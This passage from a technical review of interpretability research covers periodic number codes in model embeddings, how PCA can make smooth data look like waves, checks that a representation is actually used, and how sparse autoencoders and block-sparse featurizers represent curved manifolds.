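where r is the remainder and m is the block index, the number of whole times T goes into n. If T is 5, the number 13 has r = 3 and m = 2. A sets the distance between the class averages, and B spreads out the members of each class. The following table uses the numbers from 0 to 24, with T = 5 and A = 1.

| B | Positions of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | Positions of 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 | Best linear accuracy | Power at period 5 relative to its stronger neighbour |
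|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 100% | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 36% | 17 |
| 5 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 | 36% | 0.7 |

The averages of successive classes are 1 apart in every row, so Φ is always 50. When B is 0.1, the classes form five tight groups. When B is 1, the spike is still 17 times as strong as the next strongest peak, but the 25 numbers share nine positions, and no position holds two numbers from the same class. A classifier can therefore get at most nine numbers right, compared with five by guessing.

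When B is 5, each number's embedding is the number itself, and the classes alternate along the line. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most five stretches, one for each class, so again it gets at most nine right. In both cases, accuracy is at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N, which approaches chance as N grows.

The proof relies on cases like the last row, where the power at period 5 does not stand out from the power at neighbouring frequencies. So, strictly, the theorem is about the amount of power, not visible spikes. But the middle row shows that a prominent spike can be just as unhelpful.

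Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can use a direction in which the class averages are far apart compared with the spread within each class. The LSTM had no good direction of this kind, and its best ratio of separation to spread was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Its spread also had 8,569 times as much variance in the widest direction as in the narrowest, and the periodic signal was buried in it. A power spectrum cannot show this because it adds up all the dimensions.

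### What made the last digit readable

Fu and colleagues then trained the transformer on altered versions of the data, each missing some of the information about how numbers are used. The table gives the kappa for the last digit.

| Training data | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most two numbers visible to one another | 53 |
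| No number visible to any other | 45 |
| Context of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers exchanged for a sequence from other texts | 29 |
| Every number redrawn at random according to its frequency | chance |

The spikes hardly changed in any of these conditions. In the last one, the model can learn only how common each number is, so that information alone is enough to produce the spikes. How readable the last digit is depends on the words around the numbers and on which numbers occur together. Neither is essential, because the code weakens gradually as each is removed.

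The architecture matters too. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 70 and 80 with either optimizer. Muon was better for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, and AdamW was slightly better for Mamba-2. Word2vec embeddings reached only 29. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer's input is added to its output, raised its kappa from chance to 39 and made the spread within its classes much more even. Recurrence itself therefore does not explain the LSTM's original failure.

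When the team trained transformers only on addition, the result depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers. In sums of numbers with up to nine digits, each token held three digits, so the model had to add modulo 1,000 at every position. These models learned the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When each number was a single token, probe accuracy stayed near chance. With six-digit sums, base 15 produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead, while base 16 produced none.

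Being able to read a remainder from a model is not evidence that the model uses it. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the two models on addition, the one trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on random numbers. But training on random numbers also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, so the last digit may not be the reason for the difference. They also cite work by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues as inferring modular structure from spectra. That criticism is too broad, because both teams also removed the periodic components and found that performance fell sharply.

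### How smooth data produce waves and horseshoes

Spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 come from the data, but other waves come from principal component analysis (PCA), the usual method for plotting activations. Karkada and colleagues showed that the components for the months are approximately sines and cosines. The same is true for any other smoothly varying data, including meaningless data with no cycle.

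The random walk is an extreme example. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated a point that takes 1,000 independent random steps in 10,000 dimensions. They also proved that, in the limit of a long walk in many more dimensions than steps, the point's coordinate on component k after t of n steps is proportional to

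cos(πkt/n),

and that this component has a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component alone has 61 per cent.

A plot of the second component against the first is a parabola, because cos 2x = 2 cos² x − 1. The walk seems to travel steadily from one side to the other and turn once in the middle. Other pairs of components give more complicated Lissajous curves, the figures made by plotting one oscillation against another.

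These formulas provide a baseline for judging the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. The first six components of a random walk hold 91 per cent of the variance, compared with 95 per cent for Haiku's averages. The walk's first component alone predicts the number of steps taken with an R² of 0.986, about the same as the linear probe for Haiku's count, although the walk has no counting mechanism. A smooth curve in a few dimensions and an accurate linear probe are therefore weak evidence of such a mechanism. The interventions on Haiku make the case for one convincing.

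An arch can also reflect a real order. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They defined the distance d between two members as roughly the share of 669 votes on which they disagreed, then replaced d with 1 − e^(−d). This hardly changes small distances but shrinks large ones, so 0.1 becomes 0.095 and 1 becomes 0.63. When they mapped the members by these distances, each party formed a horseshoe.

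They proved that people spaced evenly along a single political line would form a horseshoe under these conditions. With exact distances, the method would recover the straight line. The order along the real horseshoes was informative, since it mostly agreed with independent ratings of how liberal the members were, but the bend was not a second political dimension.

Unlike in this example, a bend in a PCA plot of activations is also present in the activation space, because PCA only rotates the points and drops some dimensions. The bend's meaning is still uncertain, because smoothness alone would produce ripples. Their presence therefore cannot show that their purpose is to keep neighbouring values distinguishable, as Gurnee and colleagues propose it is.

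A plot can also show waves when none of the network's units responds in waves. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a result by M. Shinn, who found that PCA can produce oscillating components from smooth signals, or from time-shifted copies of a signal, even if none of the signals oscillates. The bell-shaped tuning curves of a family of units are shifted copies of this kind. Their principal components are waves, but each unit responds to one range of values. Dyer and Kording add that jPCA, a technique built to look for rotations, can find them where none exist.

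The same problem occurs in other fields. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) explains that the principal components of small image patches look like waves, whatever the images show, because image statistics are much the same at every position. In genetics, populations that live close together tend to be genetically similar. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) warns that this similarity creates periodic shapes on the maps, which researchers can mistake for traces of past migrations.

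*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes how to recognise such phantom oscillations in network embeddings. Each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. The study's network, trained on nuclear physics, separated even from odd numbers of protons, which smoothness would not predict. By the same reasoning, smoothness does not explain the spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, because neighbouring numbers such as 46 and 47 fall in different classes. The circle of months does fit the phantom pattern, but a real calendar code built from the same text statistics would fit it too. The fit is therefore a reason to test the circle further, but not enough to dismiss it.

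Researchers have begun to apply the warning to transformers. The LessWrong forum post *the purposeful drunkard* points out that each layer of a transformer adds its output to the previous layer's vector, so an activation's path through the layers can resemble a random walk. A plot may then seem to show one process that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used PCA to plot how models changed during training. The paper treats a turning point in the plot as meaningful only because the models' loss on unfamiliar inputs showed the same trend.

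### Checks for a working code

One safeguard is to compare the pattern with a null baseline, data that lack the proposed code, which researchers often create by shuffling the labels. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) shuffled the labels 1,000 times for each quantity they studied in two-digit addition and multiplication, using GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B. They kept a direction only if the class averages varied more along it than in at least 99 per cent of the shuffles. In unaltered activations, 89 per cent of the combinations of quantity, layer and model passed.

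Shuffling also destroys smoothness, so a random walk would easily pass this test. A more demanding baseline keeps the suspected cause and removes everything else. For a smooth curve, that could be a simulated random walk with the same number of points. For the number spikes, it is Fu and colleagues' text with random numbers, which preserves the frequencies.

Kumar and colleagues tested the shape itself by comparing periodic shapes with a cubic polynomial, which can bend but not repeat. In all 338 comparisons with strong statistical support, the best fit was either a torus or a ribbon, their name for a helix whose radius changes with the value. This is good evidence against a simple bend but weaker evidence against phantom oscillations, because those are also waves and periodic shapes might fit them better than a cubic would.

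Held-out decoding tests whether a probe works on data not used to fit it, and the difficulty of the test depends on which data the researcher holds out. Fu and colleagues held out every example of certain numbers, which is a demanding test for a last digit. For a smooth quantity such as the year, even unseen values are easy to decode, because each lies between two years the probe was fitted on along any smooth curve. Holding out a whole decade would be a harder test.

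A probe for one quantity can also succeed by reading a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product of the last digits, 21, determines the last digit of the answer. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the original shape grew or shrank. It grew in only 19 per cent of 1,330 cases, and they call the other 81 per cent "inherited". That share is partly a result of how the test works, since a quantity that depends entirely on another will almost always fail it. Still, the result shows that a clear shape often cannot be attributed to the quantity it is labelled with.

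Only interventions can show that the model depends on the pattern. Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that lay in the shape's directions with its average, which lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. Doing the same to all the directions the probe used lowered it by 12.6 points. They also checked whether intervening on the shape's directions changed the correct answer's score more than intervening on random subspaces of the same size. By this comparison, about 42 per cent of the shapes had a clear effect, and inherited shapes were as likely as the others to have one. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every test, but this count is conservative because a case had to clear a threshold at each stage.

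To show that the model uses position along the curve, a researcher has to move the activation along it and check whether the output changes in the corresponding order. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations smoothly between the averages for different values, such as days of the week, and found that the model's behaviour changed. The natural control is a step of equal length off the curve. If the model uses position, a step along the curve should change the answer to a neighbouring value, while a step off it should mostly leave the answer unchanged or make it less certain. When Engels and colleagues moved points off Mistral's circle of weekdays, the angle seemed to determine the answer, as expected.

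Fu and colleagues report no such test on their embeddings. If the LSTM's spike only reflects how often people write each number, moving the embedding of 46 along its period-10 wave should not make the LSTM treat it as a number ending in 7.

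## What sparse autoencoders do to a curved representation

Even when interventions show that a network uses a curve, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a researcher only a list of atoms, each with a direction and a strength. The SAE has to rebuild the curve from straight directions, and it can do this in several ways. We start with the circle because we can calculate exactly how much each extra atom improves the reconstruction.

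### Covering a circle with atoms

Take a circle of radius 1 around the origin and n atoms spaced evenly around it, and suppose the SAE can use only one atom at a time. For a point at an angle δ from the nearest atom, the best strength is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin² δ. Each atom covers an arc that extends π/n radians to either side of it. Averaging over that arc gives

mean squared error = ½ [1 − (n/2π) sin(2π/n)].

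An SAE that can use two atoms at a time can reconstruct any point exactly by mixing the atoms on either side. Adding atoms still lowers its sparsity penalty if that penalty is L1, the sum of the atoms' strengths. With n atoms, the sum averages tan(π/n) / (π/n), which falls as n grows.

| Atoms | Angle between neighbours | Error with one active atom | L1 penalty with two active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
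| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.013 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.003 | 1.003 |

Going from 8 atoms to 16 cuts the error by almost three quarters, although the circle still represents the same angle and the SAE has learned no new concept. The training objective rewards an SAE for dividing a curve more finely, just as it does for finding a new feature.

### When common curves use up the dictionary

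A dictionary has a limited number of atoms, so the atoms that cover a curve are not available for anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N atoms among features. If feature i appears in a fraction pᵢ of inputs and its loss with nᵢ atoms is Lᵢ(nᵢ), the SAE minimises

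Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N.

This assumes that every atom serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

Doubling the circle's atoms from 8 to 16 reduces the error by 0.037 whenever the circle is present, or 0.0046 per extra atom. Using one atom for a missing single-direction feature of length 1 reduces the error by 1 whenever that feature is present. Dividing the circle further therefore reduces the SAE's average error more only if the missing features are more than about 216 times rarer than the circle. For the next doubling, from 16 to 32 atoms, they would have to be nearly 1,700 times rarer.

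The gains from extra atoms shrink quickly on a circle and more slowly on surfaces. With one of n atoms active at a time, the error on a smooth surface of intrinsic dimension D falls roughly as n^(−2/D), because covering more dimensions at the same spacing takes many more atoms.

Michaud and colleagues assume that each feature's loss falls as n^(−β) when n atoms represent it, and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). The number of features the SAE finds then grows in proportion to its size N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to cause this shortfall. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a slowly falling loss and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million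 atoms found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends partly on whether features vary in intensity. For SAEs trained on points from a circle or a sphere of fixed radius, the loss fell gradually as the number of atoms grew, and on some of the higher-dimensional spheres the SAEs could use at least 10,000 atoms. When the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis.

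A likely reason is that an atom can respond to a narrow arc only if it has a threshold. With a fixed threshold, the arc widens for intense inputs and disappears for weak ones. Atoms without a threshold work at every intensity, but on a circle their average L1 penalty is 1.27 times the radius no matter how many evenly spaced pairs there are, so adding atoms does not lower it. The weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 were closer to cones, which suggests that real features vary in intensity. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause the problem in practice.

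Their other evidence is inconclusive. They estimated α from how often atoms fire in the SAEs of Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Firing frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative.

Michaud and colleagues looked for atoms with nearly identical neighbours, which would be expected if an SAE divided a curve finely. Such atoms were rare in Gemma Scope. They were more common in an SAE for InceptionV1, but that SAE may have learned some atoms twice. The test can detect only extreme cases, because neighbours on a circle don't reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 until there are about 26 atoms. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste atoms on manifolds.

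### How geometry affects scaling from layer to layer

If curved shapes are expensive to cover, SAEs should improve more slowly with size in layers where the activations are more curved or have more intrinsic dimensions. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this on 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For a fixed number of active atoms, they describe the reconstruction error of a dictionary with n atoms as

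error = A n^(−s) + B,

where s is the rate of improvement and B is a floor that extra atoms cannot remove. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, which is too few to estimate B, so for the main comparison they fitted s alone.

The rate varied widely between layers, and the best single predictor was the curvature of a layer's activations. Together, curvature and intrinsic dimension predicted the rate in held-out blocks of layers with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other. Formulas based only on a layer's depth predicted the rate less accurately.

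Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real models, so the team varied them separately in 150 synthetic manifolds. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how quickly the reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, consistent with the n^(−2/D) rule. Curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size, 4,096 atoms. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

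The word "wall" somewhat overstates the evidence. The error for the circle falls towards zero as atoms are added, so curvature alone doesn't create a permanent floor there. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the floors they found would persist in an infinitely large dictionary. Only six layers from real models had results for enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor. In each model, the three floors followed the order predicted from curvature, which would happen by chance one time in six.

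The study also measured the shape of all the activations in a layer, not the curve for any one quantity. A sum of many straight features might look curved by the same measures, since neighbouring activation vectors can have different features active. The results show that a layer's geometry predicts how well an SAE can reconstruct it, but they do not show that the SAE's atoms are spread along curves for weekdays or dates.

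### Capture, shattering and dilution

To find out how atoms are arranged on particular curves, Bhalla and colleagues began by defining what it would mean for an SAE to represent a manifold well. An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms S reconstructs every point x on it to within a small error ε:

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the atoms i in S.

Here dᵢ is the direction of atom i and zᵢ(x) is its strength. The group can have no more atoms than the manifold has ambient dimensions, so at most two for a circle and three for a helix.

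The alternative is tiling, in which different atoms cover different parts of the manifold. In shattering, the parts barely overlap, so one atom replaces another as you move along the curve, as in the circle with one active atom. In dilution, several redundant atoms are active at each point, the active set changes gradually along the curve, and no small group of atoms can reconstruct the whole manifold.

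Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under four conditions:

- The manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, once any constant offset has been removed.
- Exactly k atoms in the dictionary span that subspace.
- The SAE reconstructs the manifold with low error.
- The cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary, ignoring its sign, is below 1/(2k − 1).

The last condition is very strict, because a single pair of similar atoms anywhere in the dictionary breaks it. For a circle the limit is 1/3, so all atoms must be at least 70.5 degrees apart, counting opposite directions as the same. Three lines in a plane cannot all be more than 60 degrees apart, so the condition rules out any third atom in the plane of the circle. For a curve in six dimensions, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, all atoms must be at least about 85 degrees apart.

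The theorem also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that picks atoms one at a time and normally allows negative strengths. Strengths in an SAE cannot be negative, so two perpendicular atoms reach only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin. The SAE can reach the whole circle by shifting the origin or using four atoms, but four are too many to count as capture. The theorem therefore shows that capture is possible when a dictionary contains the right atoms and no competitors, but not that training produces such a dictionary.

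### A test with 48 known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues next trained SAEs on artificial data built from known manifolds. They used eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices, with six versions of each. They rescaled all 48 to the same average size and placed each in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. The TopK SAEs had 512 atoms and kept only the k strongest on each input, with k between 3 and 25.

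For each manifold, the team selected a few atoms whose directions best explained its points, then measured how much of the manifold's contribution those atoms' activity alone reconstructed. A high score with no more atoms than the manifold's ambient dimension indicates that they capture the manifold.

Scores were highest with about four active atoms. With fewer, the SAE broke the manifolds into fragments and used the same atoms for unrelated manifolds. With many more, it spread each manifold over redundant atoms. So the researcher's choice of sparsity partly determines whether an SAE's atoms form a compact coordinate system or a set of fragments.

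The best number of active atoms is less clear than this pattern suggests. The shapes have 2.6 ambient dimensions on average, so capturing four shapes at once would take 10 or 11 active atoms, but the scores peaked at four active atoms. When the team later grouped atoms by their activity, the groups matched the true manifolds most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active atoms.

### Five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B

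For a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 65,536 atoms. They compared five designs:

- Standard SAEs have an L1 penalty.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each atom.
- TopK SAEs allow a fixed number of active atoms on each input.
- BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number over a batch of inputs.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

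The team collected activations for nine quantities, including days, years, colours, temperature, age and sentence length, and repeated the test they had run on the artificial data. Reconstruction kept improving as they included more atoms, and levelled off only well beyond each manifold's ambient dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds instead of capturing them. Their published curve averages over all the manifolds and designs, so it could hide an exception.

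Individual atoms mostly covered limited, overlapping parts of a manifold. According to Goodfire's summary of the work, an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end of the temperature curve, and an atom for extreme heat was active at the other. The boundaries also depended on the SAE's design, as TopK SAEs tended to divide the weekdays by angle, whereas standard SAEs divided them with straight lines.

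The results for years were different. When the team plotted the ten most relevant atoms in each SAE against the year, most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the final digit, becoming active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. An atom that is active in 1953, 1963 and 1973 covers separate points on the curve rather than one stretch. Labels work quite well for such a code, since ten labels for digits and twenty for decades would be enough to identify any of 200 years.

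The digit atoms may partly reflect Llama's tokenizer, which splits 1973 into "197" and "3". The team recorded activations at the last token, so some of these atoms might respond to the token "3" as much as to the year.

### Grouping atoms by their activity

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many atoms, a researcher who doesn't already know what quantity the manifold represents has to work out which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail because atoms that capture a manifold may be perpendicular to one another, and atoms that tile it may be far apart. With eight atoms on a circle, those 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero, the same as two unrelated features.

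They grouped atoms by which ones are active together or avoid each other, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 when atom i is active and −1 when it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ),

where the first sum covers all pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two atoms tend to be active together, negative if they exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once the activity of all the others is known. This removes indirect links, such as two atoms that appear related only because both accompany a third.

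The regimes should produce different couplings between atoms. Atoms that capture a manifold are active together, so their couplings are positive, while atoms that shatter one exclude each other and have negative couplings. Dilution gives a mixture of the two. The method groups atoms that have strong couplings, whatever their sign, then checks whether each group's activity lies in a few dimensions.

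On an SAE for Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the team had not looked for, which seems to represent how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The model may use this group as a scale, but that remains a hypothesis without an intervention to test it.

The direct comparison with other grouping methods covered only nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. Grouping atoms by the similarity of their directions failed, but it can work when a curve has many atoms, because each atom's direction is close to the next one's and a clustering method can follow the chain. This may be why Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months.

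*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) used a still simpler method. It recorded only whether each atom in a driving model was active, then linked atoms whose on-off activity had a correlation above 0.35. This produced four clusters of 27 to 64 atoms, which reflected the intended route and the car's speed, although neither had been used to form them. However, a threshold on positive correlation cannot find shattered manifolds, because their atoms are rarely active together.

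Shattering is hard to detect by any such method when the quantity is rare. Suppose a circle is present in 1 per cent of inputs and eight atoms divide it evenly. Two unrelated atoms of the same frequency would be active together only about 1.6 times in a million inputs, so never seeing a pair active together is weak evidence that they exclude each other. In the artificial data each manifold was present in one input out of twelve. With the same eight-way split, two unrelated atoms would be active together about 109 times in a million inputs, so it would be obvious if a pair never were. Success on the artificial data may therefore not carry over to rare concepts in text.

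Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Atoms that respond to several unrelated things blur the groups. Capture and shattering should both produce clear groups, but dilution, which is what they found in Llama, does not.

### Why dictionaries differ between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different atoms. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds can explain this, because many sets of atoms cover the same curve equally well. For example, eight atoms that cover a circle would cover it just as well if they were all rotated by 20 degrees.

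For a circle, though, the usual test would not detect the rotation. Researchers generally count two atoms as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows them to be up to 46 degrees apart. With eight evenly spaced atoms, every direction in the plane is within 22.5 degrees of an atom, so each atom in one dictionary would have a match in the other. The explanation is more plausible for shapes that span three or more dimensions, where a small group of atoms can leave some directions without a close match.

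In the largest recent study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. They called an atom stable if it had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5 per cent. The table compares this design with two others at similar sparsity.

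| Type of SAE | Active atoms | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Individual unstable atoms rarely reappeared across runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE learns different axes within that shared subspace. They tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

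This supports the idea that SAEs can divide a shared subspace in different ways, but it is only loosely connected to curved representations. The subspace of GPT-2's unstable atoms had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of 768, and a subspace that large could contain many small manifolds or none. The unstable atoms were also unlike the quantities that usually form curves. They were rarely active, responded mostly to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, and contributed little to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence does not show that every unstable atom arises from a shared subspace.

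Sparsity also has a large effect on stability. Standard SAEs tile curves too but had almost no unstable atoms, so curves in the activations do not by themselves make a dictionary unstable. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active atoms increased instability. This fits the dilution account, because extra active atoms give an SAE more ways to divide the same subspace.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that in SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70m, atoms in crowded parts of the dictionary reappeared more often in other runs. An atom's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours was the best single predictor of whether it would reappear. They had expected crowded atoms to be less stable, as the tiling explanation implies, because a crowded region leaves room to rotate.

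The circle shows how this could happen even if the atoms differ, since a crowded region always contains a match at 0.7. Lim and colleagues therefore checked when the matched atoms were active. Their activity had a median correlation of 0.90, and an even higher one in the most crowded regions. If one dictionary were a copy of the other rotated by half the spacing between atoms, each atom would share only about half its arc with its match. These crowded atoms therefore do not seem to be arbitrary divisions of a curve. The result also agrees with Haiku's character count, which dictionaries of different sizes divided into similar ranges.

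Some disagreement between dictionaries arises because one has not had enough training data to settle, not because of random starts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of atoms closely matched the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to its final level much earlier.

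Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further and argue that networks have a definite set of single features, which larger SAEs recover in order of frequency. In two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 atoms had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 atoms. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs but returned in larger ones alongside their more specific versions, which should not happen if SAEs only divide everything more finely as they grow.

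Their uniqueness proof does not cover a circle centred on the origin, because it requires any small group of atoms to be linearly independent, and no three directions in a plane are. Both accounts may be right about different features, with most atoms marking definite concepts and a minority dividing up curves. Sorting atoms by whether they belong to a known manifold would be the most direct way to find out how much of the instability comes from tiling, but none of these studies did this.

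### What survives in the group

Tiling makes single atoms harder to interpret, but the atoms together can still preserve the curve. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs for Llama, the atoms' directions agreed only weakly, and their activity on random text agreed slightly better. On the points of a single manifold, however, the activity of different SAEs agreed strongly, so the different dictionaries provided similar coordinates along the curve.

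Some of this agreement follows from accurate reconstruction alone, but it is still evidence against the claim that SAEs cannot represent continuous quantities. For example, Haiku's ten character-count features are too many to qualify as capture of a six-dimensional curve, yet their activity was enough to rebuild the curve closely. For weekdays and colours in Llama, projecting the activations onto the subspace spanned by three atoms recovered the shape, although this is weaker evidence than rebuilding the curve from the atoms' activity.

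Researchers knew in advance that they were looking for Haiku's count, but finding the right group of atoms is still difficult when nobody knows the quantity beforehand. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping atoms by their activity a workaround until researchers have dictionaries that use geometric objects as their basic units.

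## Dictionaries whose unit is a subspace

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may divide a curve into pieces because dictionary learning is the wrong approach to curved representations, or only because each atom in its dictionary is a single direction. One way to find out is to keep the dictionary but change the atoms, as *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does with block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). Each atom in a BSF is a block, a group of directions that activate together and span a small subspace. If SAEs divide curves only because their atoms are one-dimensional, a single block should be able to represent a curve that an SAE would divide.

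### From single directions to blocks

Fel and colleagues use Bhalla and colleagues' model, in which an activation vector is a sum of points on a few manifolds. They also assume that each manifold lies in a small flat subspace. A description of such a vector must specify which manifolds are present and where the point on each one lies. The choice of manifolds should be sparse, because only a few are present at a time. The coordinates within a manifold's subspace should not be, because locating a point on even one curve can take several of them. An ordinary SAE limits the activity of every atom, so it discourages using several coordinates for one manifold as well as using many manifolds.

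In the simplest version, called the vanilla BSF, the encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, z = xW + b, and divides the list into blocks of equal size. It then works out each block's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The k blocks with the largest norms stay active, and all the others become zero. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the k active blocks,

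where z_g holds the coordinates of block g and the rows of D_g are its directions. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂.

Suppose a block spans the plane of a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. Every point on the circle has norm 1, so the block can stay active at every angle while its coordinates change. The point at 200 degrees, for example, has coordinates −0.94 and −0.34. The ReLU in an ordinary SAE would set both to zero, so BSFs omit the ReLU and allow negative coordinates.

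The choice of axes within a block is also arbitrary. Rotating the two directions in their plane, and the coordinates to match, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This rotation also preserves the norm, but the effect of a ReLU would depend on the axes.

A block's norm shows how strongly its concept is present, much like the strength of an SAE atom. To find where an input lies on the concept's manifold, Fel and colleagues collect the block's contributions z_g D_g over many inputs and use their principal components as axes. For images, they display the first three components as red, green and blue. In a block for rabbit faces, the nose and the eyes have different colours.

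A block's norm separates presence from position most cleanly when all points of the shape are equally far from the origin. If the block represents a line segment through the origin, its norm depends both on whether the feature is present and on where the point lies along the segment.

Fel and colleagues also derive the conditions under which counting blocks is the right penalty. Suppose each block is active with probability π, its coordinates are then spread evenly over a ball of volume V, and the activation vector contains noise of variance σ². For a fixed dictionary, the most probable code minimises

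½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π).

The penalty for an active block is the same wherever the point lies in the ball. It generally grows with the block's dimension because V does, so a larger block must reduce the error more to be worth activating.

Checking every combination of blocks would take far too long, so the three versions of the BSF use different shortcuts. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian version keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode and decode, apart from one learned scale factor. The group lasso version has no fixed number of active blocks. It shrinks every block by a learned threshold θ:

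z_g → max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0) z_g.

With θ = 0.5, a block with norm 2 keeps its direction but shrinks to norm 1.5, while a block with norm 0.4 becomes zero. A penalty on the sum of the norms tends to keep most blocks at zero.

### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on artificial data with 128 known features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Every data point was the sum of points from four features. For each feature, the team found the block whose activity best predicted whether the feature was present, then measured how much of the feature's contribution that block alone reconstructed.

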